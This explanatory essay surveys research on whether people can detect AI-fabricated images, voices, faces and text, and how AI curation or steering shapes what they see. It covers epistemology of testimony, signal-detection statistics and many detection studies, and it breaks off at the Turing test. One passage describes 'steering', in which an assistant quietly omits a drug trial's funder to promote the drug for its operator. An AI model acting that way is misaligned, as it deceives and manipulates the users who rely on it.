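# Can people tell when AI systems have shaped what they see and read?

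## What it means to detect a shaped information environment

A person's information environment is all the evidence about the world that reaches them other than through direct experience, and the order and frequency in which it arrives. Much of it now comes through screens, in news pages, feeds, search results, messages and the answers of AI assistants. AI systems can shape all of these. They can produce a photograph of an event that never happened, pick which of a thousand real posts appears at the top of a feed, or favor one side of a question in conversation. Researchers can measure whether people notice this shaping, and the warning that AI could close a "curtain of illusions" around people depends on whether they do.

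People can check very little for themselves. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that even ordinary beliefs, such as that the earth is round, depend on the word of others, and that people learn even their own birthdays from someone else. Philosophers call this kind of learning testimony. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, hardly anyone doubts that people learn from each other's word, so much of the debate is about how and when they do.

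*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of that debate, describes two main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on testimony. Critics reply that nobody has time to gather such reasons across history, medicine and biology, and that trying to do so tends to be circular, since checking Alice means asking Bill, and checking Bill means asking Carly or Alice again. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have some reason to think it false or unlikely. Their critics say this would let people believe any anonymous blogger.

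Reductionists and non-reductionists both rely on people's ability to detect unreliable testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people are entitled to believe what they are told until a warning sign appears, so nothing stops them from accepting a falsehood that gives no such sign. Reductionists need hearers to be decent judges of speakers. Some philosophers argue from social psychology that hearers are not, which would mean that people have far fewer justified beliefs than they suppose.

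### How people decide whom to believe

Epistemic trust is willingness to believe what a person, institution or machine says without checking it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) uses the term in its title for the mental mechanisms that guard people against misinformation from others. Vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to pass close by, but each pays some attention to where the others are heading and more when somebody lurches.

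Researchers disagree about whether people are always on guard in this way. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and distracted some of them while the signal appeared. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as a sign that people accept first and examine later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna is a star, because nothing follows if it isn't. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter ("Patrick is a good father"), the automatic acceptance disappeared. The reply is a good one, but it offers limited reassurance about social media feeds, where many posts have little relevance to a given reader.

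People are vigilant about both sources and content. A reliable source has to be competent on the topic and benevolent towards its audience, and people judge both, often on little evidence. They also check whether the content fits what they already believe. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor, and then hears from a friend that Gil is 22, must either drop the belief or trust the friend less. People are bad at judging honesty from behaviour. The studies that Sperber and colleagues review found that lies are hard to detect, even for trained observers and even when the liars were three years old. So people rely on track records, reputations and institutions such as medical licensing, courts and peer review.

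This vigilance works less well at the scale of a whole population. Ten people who repeat a claim add support to it only if they reached it independently, and a listener usually cannot tell whether they did. Reputations spread through the same kind of repetition. Sperber and colleagues give search engines as another example. People treat a high Google ranking as a sign of reliability although they know little about how Google produces it. They have some reason to, since the ranking has served them well before and they can still inspect the page. But AI can interfere with each of these cues. A cloned voice can imitate a trusted source, a text can be tailored to fit what the reader already believes, and one operator may run a thousand accounts that agree with each other.

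### Fabrication, curation and steering

Fabrication is presenting invented content, people or events as real. Curation is choosing, ordering or withholding items that may all be genuine. Steering happens when an assistant moves a user's beliefs or choices towards a goal that nobody has told the user about.

Fabrication, curation and steering leave different kinds of evidence. A fabricated photograph may contain a wrong shadow or conflict with other records of the same event. A curated feed can consist entirely of authentic posts, so checking each one would not reveal what the ranking left out. Steering may not be noticeable in any single reply, and may be discovered only when someone compares many conversations or learns what instructions the operator gave. Being good at spotting fake faces therefore doesn't show that a person can spot a slanted feed.

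Detection also differs in scale. A person may detect that one clip is fake, that an account habitually invents things, or that everything she sees, taken together, gives a false picture. She can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A reader who has never spotted a fake can still drop a source after it admits to inventing a story. Another reader can reject ten fake clips and remain badly misinformed because the genuine clips she sees all come from one side. To judge a whole environment, people need an independent check, meaning a source of evidence that isn't affected by whatever altered the thing being checked. For news about a distant city, a phone call to a cousin who lives there might qualify, but a second feed that runs on the same ranking program would not.

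Some everyday cases are hard to classify under these definitions. When a phone sharpens a photograph, software changes nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows what was in front of the lens, and calling it fabricated would make the word useless. If the software guesses at a blurred number plate and draws crisp digits, anyone who uses the picture to identify the car is relying on a fabrication, but anyone who uses it only to show that a car was there is not. What someone uses an image to prove is therefore a better guide to whether it is fabricated than how much it was processed.

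The same test helps when a broadcaster uses AI to dub a politician's genuine speech into Spanish, keeping her voice and matching her lips to the new words. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The dubbed speech strictly meets that definition, since the politician never spoke those Spanish words. It may still be good evidence of her policy, but it is false evidence that she speaks Spanish unless the broadcaster labels it as dubbed.

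A user who has set her feed to show friends first and hide politics knows that it is filtered because she chose the settings, but she does not know what the filter removed this week. Detecting that curation occurs is different from knowing how it has changed one's picture of the world, so the two need separate tests.

The hardest case is an accurate summary that omits one fact. For example, an assistant might summarise a drug trial accurately but leave out that the manufacturer paid for the trial. That omission is curation. If the operator set the assistant up to promote the drug, the omission is also steering, which can use either curation or fabrication. Even a careful reader could not tell from the text whether the assistant was promoting the drug, because the summary could be word for word the same either way.

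*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) calls a text AI-altered when a person wrote the draft and a model changes how it reads but not what it says. In the study, two AI models rewrote each of six real posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. Three of the instructions fit that definition. The fourth also asked the model to add an idea that was not in the post, which moves from polishing towards fabrication. Readers rated the posts with the added idea as more trustworthy and more transparent, although the more detailed instructions also made the AI's involvement easier to spot.

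### How researchers measure detection

In a typical test, people see a mix of fabricated and genuine items and judge which are which. The hit rate is the share of fabricated items they call fabricated, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items they call fabricated. A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, since someone who calls every item fabricated has a hit rate of 100%.

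Sensitivity combines the two rates:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The formula assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. The impressions from genuine items form one bell curve and those from fabricated items form another, and d' is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the viewer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. She says "fake" when her impression exceeds a cut-off. The position of that cut-off is her response bias, which researchers often report as c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A positive c means that she is reluctant to say "fake".

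For a sense of the scale, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a d' of 1.30 for listeners who had to tell human voices from generic AI voices. (In that study a hit is a human voice called human, the reverse of the usage here. The swap leaves d' unchanged and flips the sign of c.)

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* shows why detection rates are misleading without false alarm rates. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, identified 41% of AI-generated faces, against about 30% for ordinary participants. But the super-recognisers called real faces synthetic about as often, so their d', which measures how well they told the two apart, was close to zero at 0.024. Ordinary participants had a negative d', −0.47 and −0.49 in two groups, because they called real faces synthetic more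 often than they did the synthetic ones.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. It also depends on the mix of items. If one item in ten is fabricated, a viewer who never suspects anything is right 90% of the time but detects none of the fabrications. In a study by Joos and colleagues, each participant saw three altered posts and one human one. Readers were 49% accurate at telling them apart, which the researchers call near chance. But if that figure weights every post equally, answering "altered" every time would have scored 75% and answering "human" every time 25%. The 49% would then partly reflect the readers' tendency to assume a human author when unsure, which the study also found.

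An invented example shows how much the mix matters outside the laboratory. Take 1,000 items, 100 of them fabricated, and a viewer who is right 54% of the time on both kinds. She flags 54 of the fabricated items. She also flags 46% of the 900 genuine ones, which makes 414. Of the 468 items she calls fake, 54 are, so her verdict has raised the probability from 10% to about 11.5%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, apply to this problem. With hit rate H, false alarm rate F and a share p of fabricated items:

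P(fabricated, given a verdict of "fake") = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

When H equals F this shrinks to p, and the viewer might as well not have looked. The table adds two more invented viewers.

| Viewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Items called fake, of 1,000 | Of those, fabricated | Chance that "fake" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 54% of the time on both kinds | 54% | 46% | 0.20 | 468 | 54 | 11.5% |
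| Slow to say "fake" | 20% | 12% | 0.33 | 128 | 20 | 15.6% |
| Right 71% of the time on both kinds | 71% | 29% | 1.11 | 332 | 71 | 21.4% |

In an experiment with equal numbers of fabricated and genuine items, the viewer who is right 71% of the time would be correct about 71% of the items she calls fabricated. If only one item in ten is fabricated, she is wrong about nearly four in five of the items she calls fabricated. Her judgment that an item is genuine is somewhat more useful, since it lowers the probability of fabrication from 10% to about 4%.

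The viewer who is slow to say "fake" would score 54% on an even mixture, like the viewer in the first row, but her accusations are more reliable because she makes so few of them. However, she misses four fabricated items in five. Real people often resemble her. *Is this real?* found a truth bias, a tendency to answer "real", when people judged deepfake images, and *When fakes feel real* connects such a bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people believe information until they have a reason to doubt it. The bias lowers accuracy in a laboratory with many fakes, but it prevents many false accusations in a world with few. Sperber and colleagues make the related point that a tendency to accept what others say is not irrational while most communication is honest.

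### A real base rate: AI-written pages on the web

The one in ten above is invented, and measuring real prevalence takes a lot of work. For text, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, took a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). In samples from 2026, about one in ten .com pages showed such signs, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

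A detection model, not a human reader, classified these pages. The researchers took them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, and ran the text through Open Pangram, which scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew Research Center counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and an AI model substantially edited. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

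As a check, the researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, so two detectors that label most pages "human" will usually agree even if they are poor at detecting AI text. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. Together, the two figures imply chance agreement of about 90%. Pew therefore considers the tool good for tracking totals but warns against treating its score as a verdict on a single page.

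Even so, the detector's flags are much more reliable than those of the viewers in the table, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew attributes largely to misclassified human text, while the viewers had false alarm rates of 29% and 46%. If the detector's false alarm rate is still about 1%, about nine in ten of the pages it flags do contain AI writing.

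Pew's 10% figure measures AI writing, which is mostly a separate issue from fabrication. A plumber who uses a chatbot to tidy up his opening hours has fabricated nothing, and a person can invent a news story without any software. The sample also leaves out most content behind logins and paywalls, which includes much of what people read in their feeds.

### Being asked and noticing unasked

All the measures so far assess prompted detection, in which somebody has asked the viewer to judge. A person scrolling in everyday life would need spontaneous noticing, which means becoming suspicious without having been told that anything may be wrong.

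Lewis and colleagues used one deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise in a study of 1,093 people in the United Kingdom. One group watched five genuine videos. Another watched four of the same videos plus the deepfake, with no warning. Both groups were then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine videos. Without the control group, it would have seemed that about a third of viewers had detected the deepfake.

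Another group learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was one. Only 21.6% picked just the deepfake. Choosing one video at random would succeed 20% of the time, but that comparison slightly understates how well the viewers did, because nearly half chose more than one video, which automatically counted as a failure. The warning made people suspicious of genuine footage as well as the fake. The study used a single deepfake, well made for its time, and newer ones may fool more or fewer people, so the study's design is more useful than its figures. Even the unwarned groups got a small prompt, since the question "did you notice anything odd?" encourages people to search their memory in a way they don't while scrolling.

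Mentioning AI can change what people think of a message as well as how closely they read it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), readers who were told nothing about AI formed impressions of a message's sender as if the sender had written every word, although almost half the sample had used AI tools on their own messages in the previous two weeks. Readers who were told only that the sender might have used AI judged the sender more harshly. To avoid this problem, Joos and colleagues had their 214 participants first rate posts for trustworthiness and transparency, with no mention of AI, and then go back and judge who had written them.

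Outside the laboratory, researchers can study suspicions that readers raise without being asked. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) does this with marketplace reviews of books. It lists giveaways that readers can notice without judging the style, such as an author who seems not to exist, AI-generated pictures, and a chatbot's prompt and reply left in the printed text. But readers who suspected nothing have no reason to mention AI, and nobody knows which of the unsuspected books were written by a machine, so these reviews cannot show what share of AI-written books readers detect.

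## Fabricated images, voices and video

Most of the many experiments on fabricated pictures, voices and video are prompted tests. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis, combines 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to spot deepfakes, a term it uses broadly to include faces of people who do not exist. The researchers searched for studies in June and October 2024, so every fake in the collection is about two years old or older.

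| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| All media, including text | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

The researchers call all of these results chance level because every interval includes 50%. This finding is weaker than the title suggests, since the eight audio results are consistent both with listeners who do worse than chance and with listeners who do fairly well.

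The same paper also reports a pooled odds ratio of 0.64, which the researchers translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). With equal numbers of fake and genuine items, people who catch only 39% of fakes would have to judge about 72% of genuine items correctly to be right 55.5% of the time overall. The 72% is only a rough guide, because the 39% and 55.5% figures pool different sets of results, but it fits the tendency to answer "real" that other studies have found.

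The evidence on faces is more direct. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still pictures with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and people judged real faces significantly more accurately than fake ones. The average is within a point of that in *As good as chance*, yet Stockner and colleagues conclude that people beat chance. The two papers differ in statistical certainty but hardly at all in how well they find people do. Stockner and colleagues advise caution about the practical value of their result.

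Some sets of faces are exceptions to this pattern. In *AI Hyperrealism*, by Miller, Steward and colleagues, 124 adults judged White AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real people. The researchers link this to the overrepresentation of White faces in training data. Stockner and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, partly with the year of publication and the type of deepfake, so a pooled average is a poor guide to which fakes people detect, or why.

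### What gives a fake image away

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report the largest single experiment in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. In 2024 they set up a public website where visitors judged whether pictures were real. Over the whole project, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

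Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the photographs, a d' of about 1.35. That is far better than the pooled averages, partly because of the study's design. People came to the site to test themselves, and it showed them the right answer after every picture. The researchers also dropped anyone who failed to spot one obvious fake. Other choices made the test harder. The team picked its 450 images from more than 3,000 and excluded 72 pictures, nearly all of them fake, that visitors judged correctly over 90% of the time.

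Of the visitors who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right. The researchers note that only about 1% would do so by guessing. But if everyone had the same 75% chance of being right on every picture, about 24% would still get nine or ten, so the result doesn't show that a third of these visitors were experts. The gap between 24% and 34% could reflect real differences between people, but only modest ones.

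After the first five pictures, the site randomly varied how long each one stayed on the screen. Visitors identified more AI-generated images when they had longer to look, from 72% after one second to 77% after five and 82% after twenty. On real photographs they stopped improving at about five seconds, perhaps because a real photograph contains no decisive error to find. For one fake, the share of people who identified it rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

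What people find in those extra seconds depends on the kind of mistake. Kamali and colleagues sort the mistakes into five kinds:

- anatomy that is wrong, such as an extra finger
- a waxy, glossy or cinematic style
- objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions
- scenes that do not fit a culture or an occasion, such as swimwear at a funeral

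The team then examined the 218 images that visitors judged correctly less than 80% of the time. Average accuracy was about 65% whether the image had wrong anatomy, an artificial style or an object that could not work. The unworkable objects were easier to miss, though. A third of the images containing one scored between 40% and 60%, compared with just over a fifth of the images with the other two faults. More viewing time also helped most with these objects, raising accuracy by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for anatomy and style.

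When visitors explained why they thought a picture was fake, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned faulty objects, although the team found faulty objects in 59% of the harder images and faulty anatomy in 51%. The comparison is loose, because the comments also covered easy images and an AI model sorted them. Still, it suggests that many people look for faulty anatomy and miss faulty objects.

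Kamali and colleagues conclude that AI-generated images of complicated scenes are easier to identify than those of simple ones because they leave more room for errors. Their averages support this only in part. Visitors identified 72.7% of AI-generated portraits, 77.2% of full-length figures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which are the most complicated. The difference is clearer among the tenth of images that people found hardest to identify, which included about 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups.

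Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* The players were right 62% of the time, and they did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. This result and that of Kamali and colleagues can both be true, because the images Kamali and colleagues generated show people. A portrait offers fewer clues than a full-length figure with hands and shoes, but a landscape may offer even fewer, since viewers don't know exactly where a given tree should be.

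Fake pictures are also harder to detect when a person has selected them. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their selected images, ran each prompt again at least 11 times, and showed visitors all 482 results, including the bad ones. The selected images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. For the selected images that had fooled the most people, the advantage was 31 percentage points, though some of that is hindsight because the researchers grouped the images by how well they had already done. Still, with 2024 generators, someone who floods a site with thousands of unchecked pictures will leave many more clues than someone who posts one fake after discarding twenty others.

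### Newer image generators

A clue stops working once generators no longer make the mistake it relies on. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

As worded, these are hit rates, so whether 54% is "close to chance", the phrase in the title, depends on the false alarm rate. If people call 26% of real photographs fake, as visitors to the website of Kamali and colleagues did, a hit rate of 54% gives a d' of about 0.74, which is a modest but real ability. If they call 44% of real photographs fake, d' falls to about 0.25 and they are nearly guessing. The drop from 71% to 54% could therefore mean that people have lost most of their ability to spot these images, or it could partly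 mean that they have become less willing to call an image fake.

A small experiment with a recent model points to the more pessimistic reading. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave Midjourney version 7 the captions of real photographs, all beginning with "a man" or "a woman", and kept the most realistic results. The 165 participants identified 52% of the fakes and 56% of the real photographs, mistaking the other 44% of real photographs for fakes, for a d' of about 0.19. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on portraits from Midjourney versions 5 and 6 was 76%.

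That is a drop of 24 points within one product line, although the newer model may not explain all of it. Pavão used only 120 images and recruited participants largely through personal and professional contacts. He thinks they knew more about AI than most people, which should have raised their scores. Both experiments used hand-picked fakes, so selection alone does not explain the drop.

Accuracy on the real photographs also fell, from 74% to 56%, although they were no less realistic in the second experiment. Once viewers can't find mistakes in the fakes, seeing no mistakes in a photograph is no longer evidence that it is real.

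### Voices and video

Synthetic voices have improved quickly. Listeners in a 2020 study cited by Kamali and colleagues still rated computer voices below human ones for quality and clarity. By 2024, people in an experiment by Sarah Barrington and Hany Farid could not tell 20-second AI recordings from authentic ones. The generic AI voices described earlier were easier to detect. Their d' of 1.30 means that a listener with no bias towards either answer would be right about 74% of the time.

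Unlike a generic synthetic voice, a clone copies a particular speaker, so listeners have to judge both whose voice it is and whether a machine produced it. When a fraudster phones a father in his daughter's voice, recognising her probably makes him less likely to wonder whether the voice is synthetic. Experiments with strangers' voices don't measure this effect. They may also overestimate how well listeners detect clones by using clean recordings, since an ordinary phone line removes some of the detail that might reveal a clone.

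The pooled accuracy for video in *As good as chance* is 57.3%, only a few points above the figure for still images, although movement should make video easier to judge. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Matthew Groh and others in which people did much better than guessing on video deepfakes, possibly because people are specialised in following moving faces.

Many of these older videos put a new face on genuine footage, so a careful viewer could look for the join between the two. A video generated entirely from a written prompt has no such join. It can contain other mistakes, such as a body that changes shape from one moment to the next, but the older results don't measure how many people would notice them. The pooled figure for video is therefore evidence about older fakes rather than current ones.

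### Faces that people trust

A fake face can deceive people who never ask whether it is real. Someone who receives a friend request or a message from a seller is more likely to wonder whether the person looks honest. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, found that people rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Earlier research of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates faces and a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs, so that the first learns to produce faces the second classifies as real.

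Alexis McGuire and colleagues repeated the comparison with a diffusion model in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026). GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports results from two experiments. In the first, 169 people classified 96 faces as real or AI-generated and were right 58.4% of the time. In the second, participants rated faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Real faces averaged 4.03, faces from the older model 4.36 and faces from the diffusion model 4.70.

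Participants thought the diffusion faces looked less real than the older AI faces, but trusted them the most. People therefore judge realism and trustworthiness separately, and a generator can get worse at one while improving at the other. Better detection may not solve this problem, since a slightly artificial face may work better on a fake profile than a perfect imitation of a photograph.

The difference between 4.03 and 4.70 is noticeable but not enormous. People risk nothing by rating a face, so the ratings don't show whether they would lend money to someone whose face scored 4.70. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* mentions identity fraud and catfishing, in which someone uses a false identity to draw a victim into a relationship. In both, the victim sees messages, requests and excuses as well as the face, and these may raise suspicion.

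### Training, talent and confidence

People detect fakes more accurately when they are given help. In *As good as chance*, average accuracy was 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection, compared with 55.5% overall, and the gains were clearest on video. For faces, Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in such experiments, compared with 56.1% overall. Both comparisons are between one group of experiments and a wider pool, so easier fakes could explain some of the gain.

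The kinds of help covered in *As good as chance* include feedback training, AI support and caricatures, which exaggerate the flaws in a deepfake until people can see them. Of these, only the training teaches people something they can use later without a tool. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviews 40 studies found in searches up to December 2023 and describes the results of such interventions as mixed.

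Five minutes of instruction on common rendering errors greatly improved participants' performance in the study where super-recognisers had a d' close to zero, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. But this training teaches people the errors of a particular generator. If the next one draws teeth and earrings correctly, the training stops helping, and it may even do harm if people take good teeth as proof that a face is real.

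*People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (ANU, 2026) describes a study of newer AI faces by researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU). They tested 125 people, 36 of them super-recognisers. Ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and super-recognisers did slightly better than that. PC Gamer's *New research suggests folks are relying on 'outdated visual cues'* lists old signs that no longer help, including distorted teeth, glasses that merge into the skin and backgrounds that bleed into the hair.

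The researchers did find a sign that still works. Amy Dawel of ANU, quoted in Maruccia's *Fake faces generated by AI are now "too good to be true"*, explains that current AI faces tend to be unusually average, meaning symmetrical, well-proportioned and statistically typical. People who were sensitive to this did better on the test. But some real people also have very regular faces, so relying on this sign will produce false accusations. A forger can also add irregularity on purpose. Kamali and colleagues did this in 2024, when they adjusted Stable Diffusion to give their subjects wrinkles and make the pictures look like phone snapshots.

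Natural ability seems to stay useful for longer than a list of telltale errors, though researchers disagree about which ability matters. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested how well people could spot AI-generated faces and compared their scores with their other skills. According to SciTechDaily's *Forget IQ*, the best predictor was object recognition, the ability to tell similar-looking things apart. Intelligence, familiarity with AI tools and even skill at recognising faces did not reliably predict success. People's results were consistent when they took the test again.

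The Australian study found that face recognition plays a small role, while the Vanderbilt study found no reliable role for it. Both could easily be right, because the advantage measured in the Australian study was so slim. Gauthier objects to the common message that people cannot tell the difference, because some people do very well and an average hides them. Her objection is fair, but it offers little reassurance to people who don't know whether they are in that group.

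People are poor judges of their own ability to spot fakes. Participants in the Australian study were confident whether or not their scores justified it. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Pavão suggests that people overestimate their ability because they remember the fakes they caught and never find out about the ones that fooled them.

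A short quiz can mislead them further. The Australian researchers offer a 20-face demonstration on which the average score is about 11. PC Gamer's writer scored 14, and Maruccia, who scored 12 twice, wrote that he might qualify as a super-recogniser. Someone who tossed a coin for each face would score 12 or more about a quarter of the time and 14 or more about one time in seventeen. About one coin-tosser in sixteen would score 12 or more twice in a row, as Maruccia did.

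### Quizzes and everyday viewing

All of these findings come from tests that show people a picture without its context. PC Gamer objects that people in ordinary life can look beyond the picture. Someone who gets a message from a stranger can check whether the account is new, whether it posts the same thing repeatedly, and whether other accounts have posted identical text, none of which requires skill at spotting errors in fingers or shadows.

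Kamali and colleagues let visitors tick a box if they had seen a picture before, and discarded those answers, which made up 2% of the total. The picture visitors most often recognised was a real portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. Recognising a famous photograph gives someone a strong reason to think it genuine, but doesn't show how well they can detect AI from the image alone.

People taking quizzes also have the help of a warning that some pictures are fake, which changes how they answer. Often about half of the pictures are fake. Visitors to the website of Kamali and colleagues began by calling 63% of pictures fake, but became less suspicious after a few pictures. Most people are much more trusting when they look at a feed. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, a deepfake raised no extra suspicion among people who had not been warned.

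People in quizzes also look at pictures for longer than people who are scrolling. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, and their quick answers were close to guesswork. He expects people to do even worse when they scroll past a picture in a fraction of a second. But his slower participants may have been more careful people, so the study by Kamali and colleagues, which set time limits at random, is better evidence. In that study, cutting the time from twenty seconds to one lowered accuracy on AI-generated images by only ten points. Haste probably hinders people less than having no reason to be suspicious.

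Checking an account or searching for the original of a photograph takes effort, and people do it once something has made them suspicious. A woman who gets a call in her brother's voice urgently asking for money has a strong reason to be suspicious, and she can hang up and call him. The same woman may scroll past two hundred pictures that evening without checking any. Quiz scores probably underestimate how well she can protect herself from a faked call and overestimate how many fake pictures she will notice.

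## AI-written text and invented people

A fake photograph can get the shadows or the fingers wrong because a real one records light from an actual scene. Text isn't recorded from a scene, and the same sentence looks identical whether a person or a language model wrote it. A reader can only judge how a text is written, whether its claims are plausible, and whether the supposed author is likely to have written it.

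The wording of longer texts, such as articles and essays, contains evidence of their origin, but most people miss it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. The commercial detector Pangram did about equally well, though one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

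### What readers can tell from a text

Average readers do about as well as chance at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-generated self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised people's accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early model, only to about 55%. With poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

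Knowing the subject seems to help only a little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts in the style of German academic theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 0.53. In another study it covers, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell whether answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions came from AI or from experts.

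In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) make the strongest claim, that people cannot recognise AI-written news at all, but their experiment supports it only weakly. Machines wrote about 98% of the texts. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The paper also reports that participants judged a median of 12 texts each, which is hard to reconcile with 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, an average of about two each.

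The main evidence that people can do much better comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by a model given the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the freelancers judged whether a person or a model had written it, highlighted their clues and explained their judgment in a paragraph, without being told which of their judgments were right.

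Of the first five freelancers, the one who edited AI-generated text every day scored almost perfectly. The other four, who rarely or never used language models for writing, scored close to chance. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the top performer's, and all of them did well too, which makes it less likely that the first was just lucky.

The five frequent users correctly flagged an average of 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human-written ones, for a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 3.3. The four others flagged 56.7% of the AI-written articles and just over 50% of the human-written ones, for a d' of about 0.1. If one article in ten were AI-written, a frequent user would be right about three out of four times when flagging an article, and one of the others about one out of nine times. Yet the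 two groups reported similar confidence on a five-point scale, 4.39 for the frequent users and 4.03 for the others.

Both groups paid attention to vocabulary. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, though people make more mistakes. Because they took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, they mistook the work of many human journalists for AI writing.

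The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles across five experiments, including some in which the researchers had a model paraphrase its text or make it seem human. Individual readers were less reliable. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three experiments, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-pro articles written to seem human. This reader had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI text in the experiment that used Claude's articles.

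Those two cases are a reason not to assume the result still holds for 2026 models. The traces that Desai and colleagues found suggest that AI text still contains clues that a skilled reader could use, but software may be detecting patterns that people cannot see. Only repeating the experiment with current models would settle the question. The five participants were also paid to study short articles closely, so their results show what a reader can achieve rather than what most readers do.

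### Telling a person from a machine in conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation, where the reader can ask questions. Researchers have since run many versions. In the three-party version, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and then decides which is the person.

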